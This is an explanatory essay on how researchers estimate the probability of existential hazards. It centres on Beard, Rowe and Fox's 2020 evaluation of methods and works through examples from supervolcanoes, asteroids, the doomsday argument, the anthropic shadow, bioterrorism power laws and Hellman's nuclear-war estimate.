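# Thomas Rowe and co-authors on estimating the likelihood of existential hazards from records and models

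## The 2020 paper and how it judges methods

An existential hazard is a threat, such as a large asteroid or a nuclear war, that could lead to an existential catastrophe. Thomas Rowe and his co-authors define an existential catastrophe broadly, as human extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a disaster of similar scale. Astronomers, epidemiologists, philosophers and others have estimated the likelihood of such hazards and catastrophes, usually as a chance per year or per century. These estimates can help people decide how to divide money between, say, tracking asteroids and preparing for pandemics, but they are hard to produce. Human extinction has never happened, so there are no past cases to count, and as the astronomer Carl Sagan remarked, nobody could test a theory about the end of the world more than once. Researchers therefore use indirect methods, some of which are much better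 than others.

Rowe is a philosopher who works on risk and uncertainty, and since 2025 he has been an LSE Fellow in the Department of Philosophy, Logic and Scientific Method at the London School of Economics. In 2018 he was a postdoctoral fellow at Virginia Tech and also had a post at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre at the University of Cambridge. His other work that year touched on the same difficulty. Virginia Tech's *Thomas Rowe Publishes in Philosophy & Public Affairs* (2018) announced an article he wrote with Alex Voorhoeve on people who face "severe uncertainty", meaning that they cannot assign precise probabilities to all the relevant outcomes of their actions. SJ Beard, who published as Simon Beard at the time, is also a philosopher and worked at CSER.

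Rowe and Beard first compared the available methods in a 2018 CSER working paper, *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, and presented the work at that year's Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk. James Fox then joined them for a heavily revised article, which came out online in December 2019 and in volume 115 of the journal *Futures* in 2020. Open Book Publishers reprinted the article in September 2024 in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, which Beard edited with Tom Hobson.

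Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) conclude in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* that no single method is best. They more sharply criticize people who study existential risk for continuing to repeat numbers from poor applications of a method when better estimates exist.

### What the survey covered

The authors collected 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of hazard, though the main text refers to 66 sources and the notes number the entries up to 66. For the 2018 version, they started with three catalogues: a resource list by the security writer Bruce Schneier, the bibliography of a 2015 report by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong for the Global Challenges Foundation, and an early version of a semi-automated database of publications on existential risk. They then followed citations and asked colleagues.

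They sorted what they found, along with some techniques nobody had yet tried on existential hazards, into ten methods. One is purely analytical and needs no evidence about any particular hazard. It includes the "doomsday argument", which derives odds of extinction from our position among all the humans who will ever live.

Four methods use models. Extrapolation estimates a future rate from the number of past events in a known period. The authors group it with toy models, which are very simple models that estimate the likelihood of an unobserved event from a few stated assumptions. Fault trees are diagrams that trace a failure back to its causes through AND and OR gates. Bayesian networks are diagrams of linked variables, each with a table of probabilities conditional on its causes. The fourth method is to adapt a large model built for another purpose, such as a climate model.

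The other five rely on people's judgement. A researcher can give a personal opinion or average the answers to a survey. More structured options are to give more weight to forecasters with better records, take experts through a set procedure such as the Delphi technique (several rounds of answers, with anonymous summaries of everyone's reasons in between), or set up a prediction market.

By Beard and colleagues' count, 45% of the sources, or about thirty, relied at least partly on someone's subjective opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. These included every source on artificial intelligence. Beard and colleagues accept the use of expert opinion, since many sciences use it successfully, but they are concerned that the opinions were rarely collected with care.

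There is also less evidence than the count of 66 suggests, because each "source" is an entry in a list and one publication can account for several entries. An informal survey that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom ran at a 2008 conference in Oxford accounts for five. The 2018 appendix has the same problem. Ten of its 32 entries come from Pamlin and Armstrong's report, which is the only source given for ecological collapse, synthetic biology, nanotechnology and unknown risks. Rowe and Beard point out that the report relied only on the Oxford survey for its unknown risks figure, so a reader who saw the two figures in separate places might easily take them for two pieces of evidence.

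### Two meanings of probability

The numbers in the survey do not all mean the same thing. A frequentist probability comes from how often an event has occurred in past observations. If a certain kind of eruption has happened ten times in a million years, its frequency is one per hundred thousand years, and when new evidence arrives the analyst has to work the figure out again from scratch. A Bayesian probability is a degree of belief. The analyst starts with a prior, the probability assigned before taking the evidence at hand into account, and updates it with Bayes' theorem:

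P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here H is a hypothesis, E is the evidence, P(H) is the prior, and P(H | E) is the resulting belief. The prior is subjective, but the analyst must give reasons for it, and others can then challenge those reasons or continue updating from the same point.

In most sciences, enough evidence eventually outweighs the choice of prior. Beard and colleagues argue that evidence about existential hazards is so scarce that the prior strongly affects the estimate. In an invented example, a disaster that would leave survivors to record it has an annual chance of either 1% or 0.01%. One analyst gives the higher rate a 50% chance of being right, and another gives it 5%. After a hundred years without the disaster, Bayes' theorem lowers these probabilities to about 27% and 2%. The analysts' estimates of the risk in the coming year are then roughly 0.28% and 0.03%, still almost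 a factor of ten apart. After a thousand years without the disaster, both would estimate about 0.01%, but for most of the hazards in the survey, nobody has that much evidence.

This is why the authors still see a use for methods they otherwise rate poorly. Even a weak argument is worth having if it improves a prior that affects the estimate so much.

They discuss Bayesian and frequentist probabilities more or less interchangeably, on the grounds that Bayesian thinking dominates the study of existential risk while some neighbouring fields, especially public health, still prefer frequencies. This is convenient for a survey, but it hides an asymmetry that the 2018 paper states more bluntly. Frequentist estimates are unavailable without the right kind of record, so any probability given for an unprecedented event depends at least partly on a degree of belief.

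### The four criteria

The authors judge each method on four criteria. *Rigour* is how well a method uses the limited evidence, including whether it can draw on many kinds of information and expertise, whether it has a suitable way of combining them into a final judgement, and how easily it can take in new information. *Uncertainty* covers whether the method lets researchers express how unsure they are, whether it tends to ignore or compound sources of uncertainty, and whether it helps researchers notice their own biases. *Accessibility* covers the time and expertise a method requires, and any other obstacles to its use by the small interdisciplinary groups typical of the field. *Utility* covers whether scientists and non-scientists find the result credible, whether it helps in choosing policies, and whether the exercise teaches people how to manage the risk.

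The authors grade each method on each of four criteria as Very Low, Low, Medium or High. They also use in-between grades such as High/Medium, and mark the grades they are less sure of with an asterisk. They call the assessment informal and say the criteria need not matter equally, since the importance of each depends on what the estimate is for. They also mention that the evaluators did not always agree.

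The grades are informal, as a comparison with a similar table in the 2018 working paper shows. Rowe and Beard rated individual opinion High for its ability to handle uncertainty in 2018, but the 2020 grade was Very Low. Extrapolation fell from High to Low for rigour. The grade for opinion fell because the definition changed. The 2018 criterion was about producing a useful result even when uncertainty is high, which a confident guess always does, while the 2020 criterion was about measuring uncertainty and resisting bias, which guesses do badly. The later definition is surely better, but a grade that can change this much when the criterion is reworded is not a measurement, and the authors' reasons for each grade are more useful than the grade itself.

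Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel had already compared an overlapping set of methods in 2013. They used nine criteria, including transparency, ease of updating and accuracy in other contexts, and also declined to rank the methods overall.

### What an estimate is for

In the working paper, Rowe and Beard distinguish three uses of a probability estimate. The distinction explains much of what looks like carelessness in this literature.

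An estimate made to *predict* has to be accurate, because someone, such as an insurer, will multiply it by a cost. An estimate made to *prioritise* only has to put the risks in the right order. A government that knows one catastrophe is more likely than another may be able to act without knowing how likely either is. The requirements are weaker still for an estimate made to *coordinate*. It gives people who disagree a figure they can all accept for now, so that other work can go ahead, or it gets the attention of an audience that won't listen without a number. If everyone accepts that a risk is at least a certain size, that may be enough for them to agree that it matters, even if the bound is far from the true value.

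Problems arise when a number made for one of these purposes is used for another. Rowe and Beard give the example of the economist Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of the economics of climate change for the British Treasury. It contains one of the most widely cited figures for human extinction, which they report as a 10% chance by the end of the century. Stern needed the figure for a discount rate, the rate at which an economic analysis gives less weight to benefits the further off they are. One reason to discount the distant future is that there may be no people left to benefit. A 10% chance of extinction over a century comes to about 0.1% a year. The figure does not measure how dangerous climate change is.

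Rowe and Beard think Stern chose the 10% figure to give the highest discount rate that seemed justifiable, for an audience that mostly wanted an even higher one. They count this as coordination and warn against treating the number as an attempt to estimate the real risk. They also suspect that it was partly influenced by the astronomer Martin Rees, who had put the odds of our present civilisation surviving the century at no better than fifty-fifty. Their account of Stern's motives is an interpretation, but the warning holds without it, because the 10% comes from a discussion of discounting and would mean something different in a table of extinction forecasts.

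An estimate can alter the risk it describes, because people who take a hazard more seriously may do more to prevent it. Beard and colleagues deal with this by assuming "business as usual", meaning that people keep reducing each risk about as much as they did at the time of the assessment. They suspect that this usually overstates future risk because it leaves out new technology and better government, though they allow that economic development can also make global systems more fragile.

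### From an event to a catastrophe

As its authors say, the survey is mainly about the chance of events such as nuclear war, not the chance that civilisation ends. Some of the studies they collected estimate the chance of extinction, some use a lower threshold such as a global catastrophe, and some do not specify how bad the event would be. The nuclear entries in the 2018 appendix mostly give the chance of a war, but most of the existential danger comes from nuclear winter, which only some wars would cause. The figures therefore can't be compared directly.

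Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, made this the first point of a reply in *Futures* later in 2020. Baum (2020), in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, writes the probability of an existential catastrophe from a given event as a product:

P(catastrophe) = P1 × P2

P1 is the chance that the event happens. P2 is the chance that, if it does, its severity reaches the threshold for an existential catastrophe. Baum sets this threshold at the collapse of civilisation, following the usage of Beard and colleagues. An analyst finds P2 by estimating a probability distribution for how severe the event might be and taking the share at or beyond the threshold.

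Pamlin and Armstrong's report put the chance over a century of a nuclear war bad enough to start a slide towards permanent collapse at 5%, and the chance of one that ends in permanent collapse or extinction at 0.005%. Dividing the second by the first gives an implied P2 of one in a thousand. For pandemics, the same division gives one in fifty thousand. These figures are expert opinions and shouldn't be relied on, but they show how much lower the chance of a catastrophe can be than the chance of an event that could lead to it.

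An analyst can often estimate P1 using the ordinary conventions of risk analysis. P2 depends on whether the survivors could feed themselves, keep order and rebuild, and there is much less evidence about that.

Michael Aird, commenting on Baum's reply, added that the threshold is uncertain too. Nobody knows whether a war would have to destroy every state and kill 99% of humanity to rule out recovery, or whether something much smaller would be enough. Aird suggested giving the threshold a probability distribution. Suppose, hypothetically, that a war has a 20% chance of killing at least half of humanity and a 1% chance of killing at least 99%. An analyst who puts the threshold at half gets a P2 of 20%, and one who puts it at 99% gets 1%. An analyst who thinks the two thresholds equally likely should put P2 at 10.5%. Almost all of that comes from the possibility that losing half of humanity would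 rule out recovery, which a fixed threshold of 99% would have left out.

In addition to this uncertainty about the world, researchers disagree about definitions. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, cites one definition of a global catastrophe that requires at least 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another that requires the deaths of at least a tenth of the world's population, about eighty times as many deaths. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves rejects even the seemingly safe definition of an existential catastrophe as human extinction.

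Asteroids show how uneven knowledge of a hazard can be. They are among the best understood hazards on the P1 side, but the research that Baum (2018) surveyed in *Uncertain human consequences in asteroid risk analysis and the global catastrophe threshold* dealt mainly with the physical and environmental effects of a collision. Researchers recognised that the human consequences were a major unknown but left some of them out altogether, including the possibility that someone mistakes the explosion for a nuclear attack and retaliates.

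## Estimating from the historical record: asteroids, supervolcanoes and human survival

Extrapolation is the simplest of the model-based methods in the survey. If n events happened in T years, the estimated rate is

rate = n / T

and the chance of at least one event in the next t years is

P = 1 − exp(−rate × t)

When the answer is small, it is almost the same as the rate multiplied by t.

Supervolcanoes suit this method because they leave deposits that geologists can date. A super-eruption throws out at least a trillion tonnes of material, which is magnitude 8 on one scale that volcanologists use. Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, lists four from the last 100,000 years: Toba in Indonesia, Taupo in New Zealand, Aira in Japan and Atitlán in Guatemala. That is an average of one per 25,000 years, or a chance of about 0.4% over the next century. Luck can greatly affect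 such a small count, so the standard 95% interval for the rate is wide, from about one event per 10,000 years to one per 90,000.

The second formula is valid only if the rate is constant and the events are independent, so that an eruption is no more likely after a long quiet spell than after a short one. People often mistake "once every 25,000 years" for a timetable, but it is an average. ZME Science (2017) quoted a warning that the lack of a super-eruption in the last 20,000 years "does not imply that one is overdue". Rowe and Beard borrow an example from the risk analyst Gordon Woo. Six earthquakes struck Parkfield, California, between 1857 and 1966, roughly 22 years apart, so the next was expected in 1988, but it came in 2004. Rowe and Beard treat this as evidence against extrapolation, but the mistake at Parkfield was to expect regular intervals, which the formula above doesn't require.

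A changing rate is a more serious problem. Melting ice caps take weight off the rock beneath them, which can increase volcanic activity. Wolff, Burke and colleagues (2023) mention sea level and plate tectonics as other possible influences in *Frequency of large volcanic eruptions over the past 200 000 years*. A longer record contains more events, but the rate is also more likely to have changed over that time.

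### How often supervolcanoes erupt

The main supervolcano figures in Rowe and Beard's appendix come from a 2008 article by Bethan Harris. Harris gave a 75% chance of an eruption of the largest class in the next million years and a 1% chance of one within the next 460 to 7,200 years. Rowe and Beard found the same figures in a 2004 paper by Ben Mason and colleagues.

Under the formula, a 1% chance within 7,200 years implies a rate of about 1.4 eruptions per million years, and a 1% chance within 460 years implies about 22 per million, sixteen times as high. The 75% figure also corresponds to 1.4 per million, so it is the bottom of the range, although it looks like a central estimate. At the top of the range, an eruption within a million years would be practically certain. Tonn and Stiefel cited the same article for a rate of 20 per million, about fourteen times the rate implied by the 75% figure.

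The best current estimate is higher than anything in that range. Rougier, Sparks and colleagues (2018), in *The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions*, put the average time between super-eruptions at 17,000 years, with a 95% interval from 5,200 to 48,000. That is about 59 per million years, or a 0.6% chance per century (0.2% to 1.9% across the 95% interval). Mason's team had counted 42 super-eruptions over 36 million years. Over that long, erosion and burial destroy much of the evidence, and every missing eruption lengthens the estimated time between eruptions. The period also includes two bursts of intense volcanism, which makes a constant rate doubtful.

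Rougier and colleagues took a database of 1,379 eruptions from the last 100,000 years and plotted the running total for each band of magnitudes. If the rate is constant and the record is complete, the total should rise in a straight line, so a bend shows roughly how far back the record is complete. They discarded everything older than the bend. This left only about the last 2,000 years for most magnitudes, but they kept the full 100,000 years for the largest eruptions. They then fitted a smooth curve through all the bands, so that data on the more common smaller eruptions helped them estimate the rate of the rare large ones.

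This is more careful than dividing n by T, but it depends on a disputed assumption. Deligne, Coles and Sparks (2010), in *Recurrence rates of large explosive volcanic eruptions*, found that a curve fitted to eruptions up to magnitude 7 gave an upper size limit well below the largest known eruptions. They concluded that different mechanisms operate above magnitude 7. If so, small eruptions are a poor guide to super-eruptions, and Rougier and colleagues accept that their smoothing would then be inappropriate. They also suspect that up to about eight eruptions near the super-eruption threshold are still undiscovered, because the four on record fall below the curve. Still, the simple count of four in 100,000 years, which needs no curve, gives an interval of 25,000 years, well inside their range.

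Beard and colleagues object that existential risk researchers keep citing a 1990 estimate by the volcanologist Robert Decker, which is higher than most others and which volcanologists often regard as pessimistic. They are right that researchers shouldn't keep using an estimate just because others have. But their discussion does not cite the 2018 result, which appeared about two years before their article and suggests that most of the older estimates were too low. A 2016 article by the philosopher Émile (then Phil) Torres gave a rate of one eruption per 50,000 years without citing a source. That rate is near the top of Harris's range but slightly below the lowest rate in Rougier's.

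All these numbers describe the eruption. The chance that civilisation would then collapse is a separate factor, and Baum points out that nobody has studied how large an eruption would have to be to cause that.

### Asteroids: from an average to a list of orbits

Bostrom wrote in 2006 that an asteroid would have to be considerably more than a kilometre across to pose an existential risk, and that such objects hit Earth less than once in 500,000 years on average. The planetary scientist Clark Chapman estimated in 2004 that the chance of an extinction-level impact is one in ten million per year. Rowe and Beard's appendix also quotes Chapman's figure as "1 in 100,000", which matches the annual figure only if it is the chance per century. Bostrom's and Chapman's estimates are compatible, since Bostrom gave an upper limit and Chapman considered only impacts bad enough to cause extinction.

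An average of this kind is the best anyone can do without knowing where the asteroids are. But once astronomers have worked out an asteroid's orbit well enough to rule out a collision for the next century, that asteroid adds nothing to the century's risk. Baum reports that surveys have found more than 90% of the large near-Earth objects and that none of those found is on course to hit Earth. If the undiscovered ones are no more dangerous than the rest, the remaining risk from large asteroids is roughly a tenth of the historical average. With Chapman's figure, that would be about one in a hundred million per year.

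The probability that a particular asteroid will hit Earth reflects astronomers' uncertainty about its path, not how often asteroids of that size arrive. In December 2024 astronomers discovered 2024 YR4, which is about 60 metres across and far too small to threaten civilisation. On 18 February 2025 NASA put the chance that it would hit Earth in 2032 at 3.1%. Within a week, further observations had cut the figure to about 0.004%, although the asteroid's path had not changed. Early observations left a wide range of possible positions for 2032, and Earth lay within that range. As the range narrowed, Earth at first took up a larger share of it, so the probability rose. The probability fell when the range no longer included most of the paths that led to a collision.

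Beard and colleagues class Bostrom's average as extrapolation, Chapman's estimate as individual opinion and NASA's orbital work as the use of an existing model, which they rate as the most rigorous approach. The asteroid case supports that ranking, at least for the next century, because the orbits give information that a count of past impacts cannot.

### What 200,000 years of survival can rule out

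Human extinction has happened zero times, and n/T then gives a rate of zero, which nobody should believe. A better approach is to ask which extinction rates would have made humanity's survival so far very unlikely. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, did this for natural causes, including any that scientists have yet to identify. If the extinction rate is a constant μ per year, the chance of surviving t years is

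P(survival) = exp(−μt)

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the extinction rate were one in 14,000 per year, the chance of surviving that long would be less than one in a million. At one in 87,000 per year, it would be about one in ten. The researchers therefore conclude that the natural extinction rate is almost certainly below one in 14,000 per year and probably below one in 87,000. If they count from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, the second bound falls to one in 870,000.

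These are upper limits, so the true rate could be far lower. They are also based on the probability of the record given the rate, not the probability of the rate given the record. By Bayes' theorem, a one in ten chance of survival reduces the odds on that rate by a factor of ten compared with a rate close to zero. That is useful evidence, but it would not convince someone with strong independent reasons to think the rate was high. The one in a million result is much harder to dispute.

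Baum uses a simpler rule for events that have never happened, estimating the annual probability as 1/(3n) after n years without one. This gives about two in a million per year for 200,000 years, and about 0.4% per year for the 77 years between the first nuclear weapon and Baum's article. The second figure is higher because the record is shorter, and the rule would give the same 0.4% for anything else that began in 1945, even something harmless. A short record therefore can't rule out a high risk, but it isn't evidence of one, although some researchers see a contrast of this kind as a sign that human-made risks are much greater than natural ones.

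### The doomsday argument

In 1993, the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott also started from 200,000 years of human history, but he assumed that the present is a random moment in humanity's total lifespan. On that assumption, there is a 97.5% chance that at least 2.5% of the lifespan has passed, and the same chance that at least 2.5% remains. If at least 2.5% remains, the future is at least 2.5/97.5, or 1/39, as long as the past, which is about 5,100 years. The chance that humanity ends sooner than that is therefore 2.5%. By the same reasoning, there is a 2.5% chance that humanity lasts more than 39 times as long as its past, or another 7.8 million years.

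Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assume that the risk of extinction from natural causes is constant, and use humanity's survival so far to test how high it could be. Gott assumes nothing about hazards, only that the present is a typical moment. His argument covers every cause of extinction, including human ones, but it would have given almost the same estimate just before the first nuclear weapon was built as just after.

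Beard and colleagues rate analytical arguments like Gott's Very Low for rigour, handling of uncertainty and utility, but High for accessibility, because anyone can do the calculation. The results depend heavily on which version a researcher chooses, how long human history is taken to be, and whether the risk is spread evenly over time. Gott's rule implies a chance of extinction in the next century of about 0.05%. Another version, published by Fergus Simpson in 2016, gives 20%, which is 400 times as high. That range is too wide to be much help even to someone who only wants a prior. Researchers could show this sensitivity by repeating the calculation with different assumptions, but Beard and colleagues say they seldom do.

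### The anthropic shadow

The survival record may also mislead, because nobody could find evidence of a past catastrophe that had wiped out their own ancestors. This gap in the record is called the anthropic shadow. If it biases estimates, counts of past disasters make the worst ones look rarer than they are.

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, describe an extreme case in which life's survival on Earth for nearly four billion years would not show that planet-sterilising events are very rare. Even if such events destroyed a typical region of space every 10,000 years, any observers would still find themselves in a region that had escaped so far.

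To avoid the problem, Tegmark and Bostrom used Earth's formation date, which their own survival did not guarantee. Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which is late for a habitable planet. If sterilising events were frequent, few regions would last long enough to produce late planets, and nearly all observers would live on early ones. Tegmark and Bostrom took an existing estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each time and reduced the number for later planets according to the assumed rate of destruction. They then calculated how likely an observer would be to live on a planet that formed as late as Earth. They concluded with 99.9% confidence that sterilising events happen no more than about once per billion years.

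This clever method works only for a narrow set of hazards, such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. It does not work for disasters that would kill humanity but spare other life, or for most disasters that humans might cause. Particle accelerators are an exception, because cosmic rays produce similar collisions in nature. A safety report on the Brookhaven collider suggested that natural collisions would trigger any such disaster at least a thousand times as often as accelerators would. On that assumption, Tegmark and Bostrom put the annual risk from accelerators below one in a trillion.

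Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested whether the shadow undermines their bound. They supposed that early humans had to take some further step, such as developing language or writing, before anyone could study the record. If the step happens by chance at a constant rate, the bias changes their limits by less than a factor of two, however unlikely the step is. In a world with a high extinction rate, the few species that reached the step would have done so unusually quickly, so their scientists would look back on a much shorter history than humanity's. The bound fails only if the step always takes a nearly fixed time, say 195,000 years. Humans would then have had to survive the first 195,000 years before anyone could ask the question, and only the last 5,000 would count as evidence. The researchers find this implausible because biological and cultural change always involves some chance.

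Others deny that there is a bias to correct. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts that some histories are unobservable but argues that this does not distort estimates from the historical record. A 2022 forum post, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, had already argued for ignoring the effect, though its author was "extremely uncertain". A central question is whether people should treat their own existence as evidence. Suppose the chance of surviving to the present was either 90% or 10%, and both seemed equally likely beforehand. Bayes' theorem favours the safer history by nine to one if survival counts as evidence, but the odds stay even if observers must set their survival aside because they could not have observed anything else.

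For supervolcanoes and most asteroids, it matters little whether estimates are corrected for the anthropic shadow, a possible bias that arises because people can only observe a past that humanity survived. The effect is strongest for events that leave no survivors, and people have lived through several super-eruptions. Beard and colleagues list it as a general problem for extrapolation, but it matters much more for estimates of extinction than for estimates of how often a hazard occurs.

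### When the world has changed

David Manheim and Baum raise a objection unrelated to selection effects, that the population threatened by natural hazards has changed even if the hazards have not. In a 2018 paper on pandemics, Manheim argued that air travel, crowded cities and factory farming may make the risk higher than the historical evidence implies. Tens of thousands of years ago, a deadly pathogen might have killed one isolated group and died out with it, leaving no trace for archaeologists, whereas the same pathogen could now spread around the world.

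Baum extends the argument to other natural hazards. In 1859 a solar storm, the Carrington event, disrupted telegraph systems. Estimates of how often storms of that size occur range from once a century to once in 500 years, so humanity has lived through at least hundreds of them. For nearly all that time they did no harm, because there were no power grids or satellites to damage. Recent evidence suggests that the Toba eruption was less devastating for humans than researchers once thought, but the survival of small groups of foragers is weak evidence that a civilisation dependent on global trade for its food would survive.

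Snyder-Beattie and colleagues anticipated part of this. They restrict their bound to risks that have stayed constant or fallen, and mention natural diseases that modern technology helps to spread as a borderline case. Baum's stronger point is that the bound covers only extinction, even though the collapse of civilisation may matter nearly as much. Civilisation in any form is about 10,000 years old. Under the same formula and one-in-ten standard, that record rules out only collapse rates above about one in 4,300 per year, or 2.3% per century. The 200-year record of industrial society gives a limit of more than 1% per year, which is too high to be reassuring. So although the survival record is good evidence that nature is unlikely to exterminate humanity soon, it is very poor evidence that modern civilisation could withstand a super-eruption.

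### Why the rating fell

In 2018 Rowe and Beard rated extrapolation High for rigour and simplicity, Low for handling uncertainty, and Medium for ease of communication and use. In 2020 Beard and colleagues rated extrapolation and toy models together, giving them Low for rigour, uncertainty and utility, and High for accessibility.

Beard and colleagues gave the method low marks partly because geological records are open to interpretation, and researchers who approach the same data differently can get very different answers. They quote the geophysicist Jeffrey Love, who compared his own estimate for another Carrington event with someone else's and concluded that the probability was "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely". Researchers can calculate a margin of error when they extrapolate, but it doesn't account for the possibility that conditions have changed. On utility,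 Beard and colleagues think the results are most persuasive to people who overestimate how objective the record is, which they call potentially dangerous.

The two tables are hard to compare. The 2018 scale had three steps and the 2020 scale had four, so a Low was the worst mark in 2018 but the second worst in 2020. Rigour also changed meaning. In 2018 it was mainly about how arbitrary an estimate was. A count of real events does well by that standard but less well on the broader 2020 criterion, because it uses only one kind of evidence. The merger with toy models also brought in estimates that rely on much bolder assumptions than a count of eruptions does.

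The order of methods within each table is a better guide, because it does not depend on the scale. In 2018 extrapolation ranked well above an individual's opinion for rigour. In 2020 it ranked slightly below, with extrapolation rated Low and an individual's opinion Low/Medium. The 2020 order is hard to accept for supervolcanoes, where Rougier and colleagues set out their data, corrections and margins of error for anyone to check. Rowe and Beard's advice in the 2018 paper is more useful than either table. They wrote that extrapolation is extremely useful for natural hazards whose frequency is fairly easy to determine, and may be worse than useless for hazards that humans create or that involve very high uncertainty.

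## Toy models for events that have never happened

Nobody has killed billions of people in a terrorist attack or fought a full-scale nuclear war, so there are no past cases to extrapolate from. Beard and colleagues describe two common designs for a toy model of such an event. In one, the analyst assumes that events of all sizes follow the same distribution and uses the small ones to estimate the chance of an enormous one. In the other, the analyst breaks the unprecedented event into steps, estimates the probability of each step given the ones before it, and multiplies these probabilities together.

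### From small attacks to enormous ones

A power law is a distribution in which each tenfold rise in size cuts the probability by the same factor. If the smallest events have one casualty, the chance that an event has at least x casualties is

P(X ≥ x) = x^(−a)

With an exponent a of 0.5, each tenfold rise in casualties divides the probability by 10^0.5, or about 3.2. An attack with at least 1,000 casualties is then about 32 times rarer than an attack with at least one.

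Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, used this exponent to estimate the risk of human extinction from bioterrorism. The chance that an attack kills more than 5 billion people comes out as

(5,000,000,000)^(−0.5) ≈ 0.000014

or 1.4 in 100,000. They assumed one attack a year and guessed that 10% of attacks on that scale would eventually lead to extinction, for instance because society broke down. That gives an annual risk of 1.4 in a million.

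Rowe and Beard describe the 0.5 differently, as the ratio between the likelihoods of attacks one order of magnitude apart. Taken literally, that would mean each tenfold rise in severity halves the probability. The chance of 5 billion deaths would then be about 1.2 in 1,000, which is about 85 times too high. The original article uses similar wording but then makes clear that 0.5 is an exponent.

Over such a long extrapolation, small changes in the exponent greatly change the result. An exponent of 0.4 instead of 0.5 makes it about nine times as high, and the data can't distinguish between the two. According to Rowe and Beard, the 0.5 comes from *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007), which used data on only 19 chemical or biological attacks. That paper reports an exponent of 1.5, with a standard error of 0.2, for the probability of each exact size.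 Subtracting one gives the exponent for attacks of that size or larger, so the 0.5 has the same standard error. Moving from one standard error below 0.5 to one above, or from 0.3 to 0.7, would change the annual extinction risk from about one in 8,000 to about one in 60 million, a difference of more than 7,000 times.

The inputs also don't quite match. Clauset and his co-authors counted injuries as well as deaths, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie applied the curve to deaths alone. Clauset and his co-authors warn that the figure for the largest attack in the data, 5,012 casualties from the release of sarin gas in Tokyo, is too high. Their data cover 19 attacks with at least one casualty over about 38 years, or one every two years. Millett and Snyder-Beattie used a rate of one a year, taken from a list that includes many incidents in which nobody was hurt. Combining that rate with this curve roughly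 doubles the estimated risk.

It is harder to tell whether the curve continues at all beyond the recorded attacks. An attack with 5 billion casualties would be about a million times as large as the largest on record. The data do rule out some alternatives, such as an exponential distribution, which one model of influenza pandemics assumes. Its tail is so much thinner that, with the same average of 274 casualties per attack, it would give the Tokyo figure a probability of about one in 90 million. But 19 attacks are too few to rule out a distribution that follows a power law up to several thousand casualties and then falls more steeply.

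A good theory of why the power law appears might settle this. Cederman (2003), in *Modeling the Size of Wars*, called the power law for wars between states "a regularity in search of a theory" and proposed a model to explain it. For terrorism, *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009) points out that many mechanisms can produce a power law, and that researchers know very little about the social and political processes involved. The mechanism matters because it may stop working at large sizes. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) found that civil wars tend to de-escalate once they become very large, while wars between states remain at risk of escalating further, a difference that extending a single curve through both kinds of war would miss.

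The choice of which attacks to include matters even more. For all terrorist attacks with casualties, Clauset and colleagues found a much steeper curve, with an exponent of about 1.5 for attacks of a given size or larger. Extending that curve gives an annual chance of 5 billion casualties hundreds of thousands of times lower than Millett and Snyder-Beattie's, even though it covers far more attacks each year. There is good reason to treat biological weapons separately, because a disease, unlike a bomb, can spread. But the exponent is consistent with 17 of the 19 attacks having been chemical, and chemicals don't spread from person to person either.

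Millett and Snyder-Beattie call their extrapolation "naive" and claim only a rough order of magnitude. They used it to compare the value of preventing extinction with that of preventing smaller attacks, which doesn't require a precise estimate. Because they counted all future generations, preventing extinction came out at least 100 times more cost-effective even on their lowest estimate, 1.6 in 100 million per year. An exponent of 0.7 gives almost the same number, so their comparison would still hold despite that error. Their extrapolation is much less useful to someone who needs the actual probability. The 2008 Oxford survey, which they also used, gave a median of 2% for extinction from an engineered pandemic by 2100. Converted to an annual rate, that is about 150 times their power-law figure for terrorism.

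### Hellman's chain of steps to nuclear war

In 2008 the engineer Martin Hellman estimated the chance that a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would lead to a full-scale nuclear war. He multiplied four terms, which Rowe and Beard set out.

| Step | Probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| An event that could start a crisis | 0.06 per year | Count of three events in 50 years |
| The event becomes a crisis like that of 1962 | 1/3 | One of those three events did |
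| Someone uses a nuclear weapon | 0.1 to 0.5 | Estimates by people involved in the 1962 crisis, with the lower end raised |
| Full-scale nuclear war follows | 0.1 to 0.5 | Personal estimates by President Kennedy and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara |

The product is

0.06 × 1/3 × (0.1 to 0.5) × (0.1 to 0.5) = 0.0002 to 0.005

or 0.02% to 0.5% per year. Over a century that comes to between 2% and 39%. In 2011 Hellman gave a figure of 10% per century for nuclear war. Rowe and Beard say that it draws on the lower end of the earlier range, but the lower end gives only 2%. A rate of 0.1% per year, the geometric middle of the range, would give about 10%. All these figures are for the war itself, which is P1 in Baum's formula, and not for the collapse of civilisation.

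The first two terms come from the same three events, so they are not separate pieces of evidence. Their product is just the rate of one Cuban missile crisis in 50 years. The other two terms are guesses, and the whole width of the range comes from them. The people involved in 1962 had put the chance of nuclear use as low as 0.01. Hellman raised the lower end to 0.1 because they had made their estimates before anyone in the West knew about the Soviet battlefield nuclear weapons in Cuba. Without that adjustment, the bottom of the range would be 0.002% per year.

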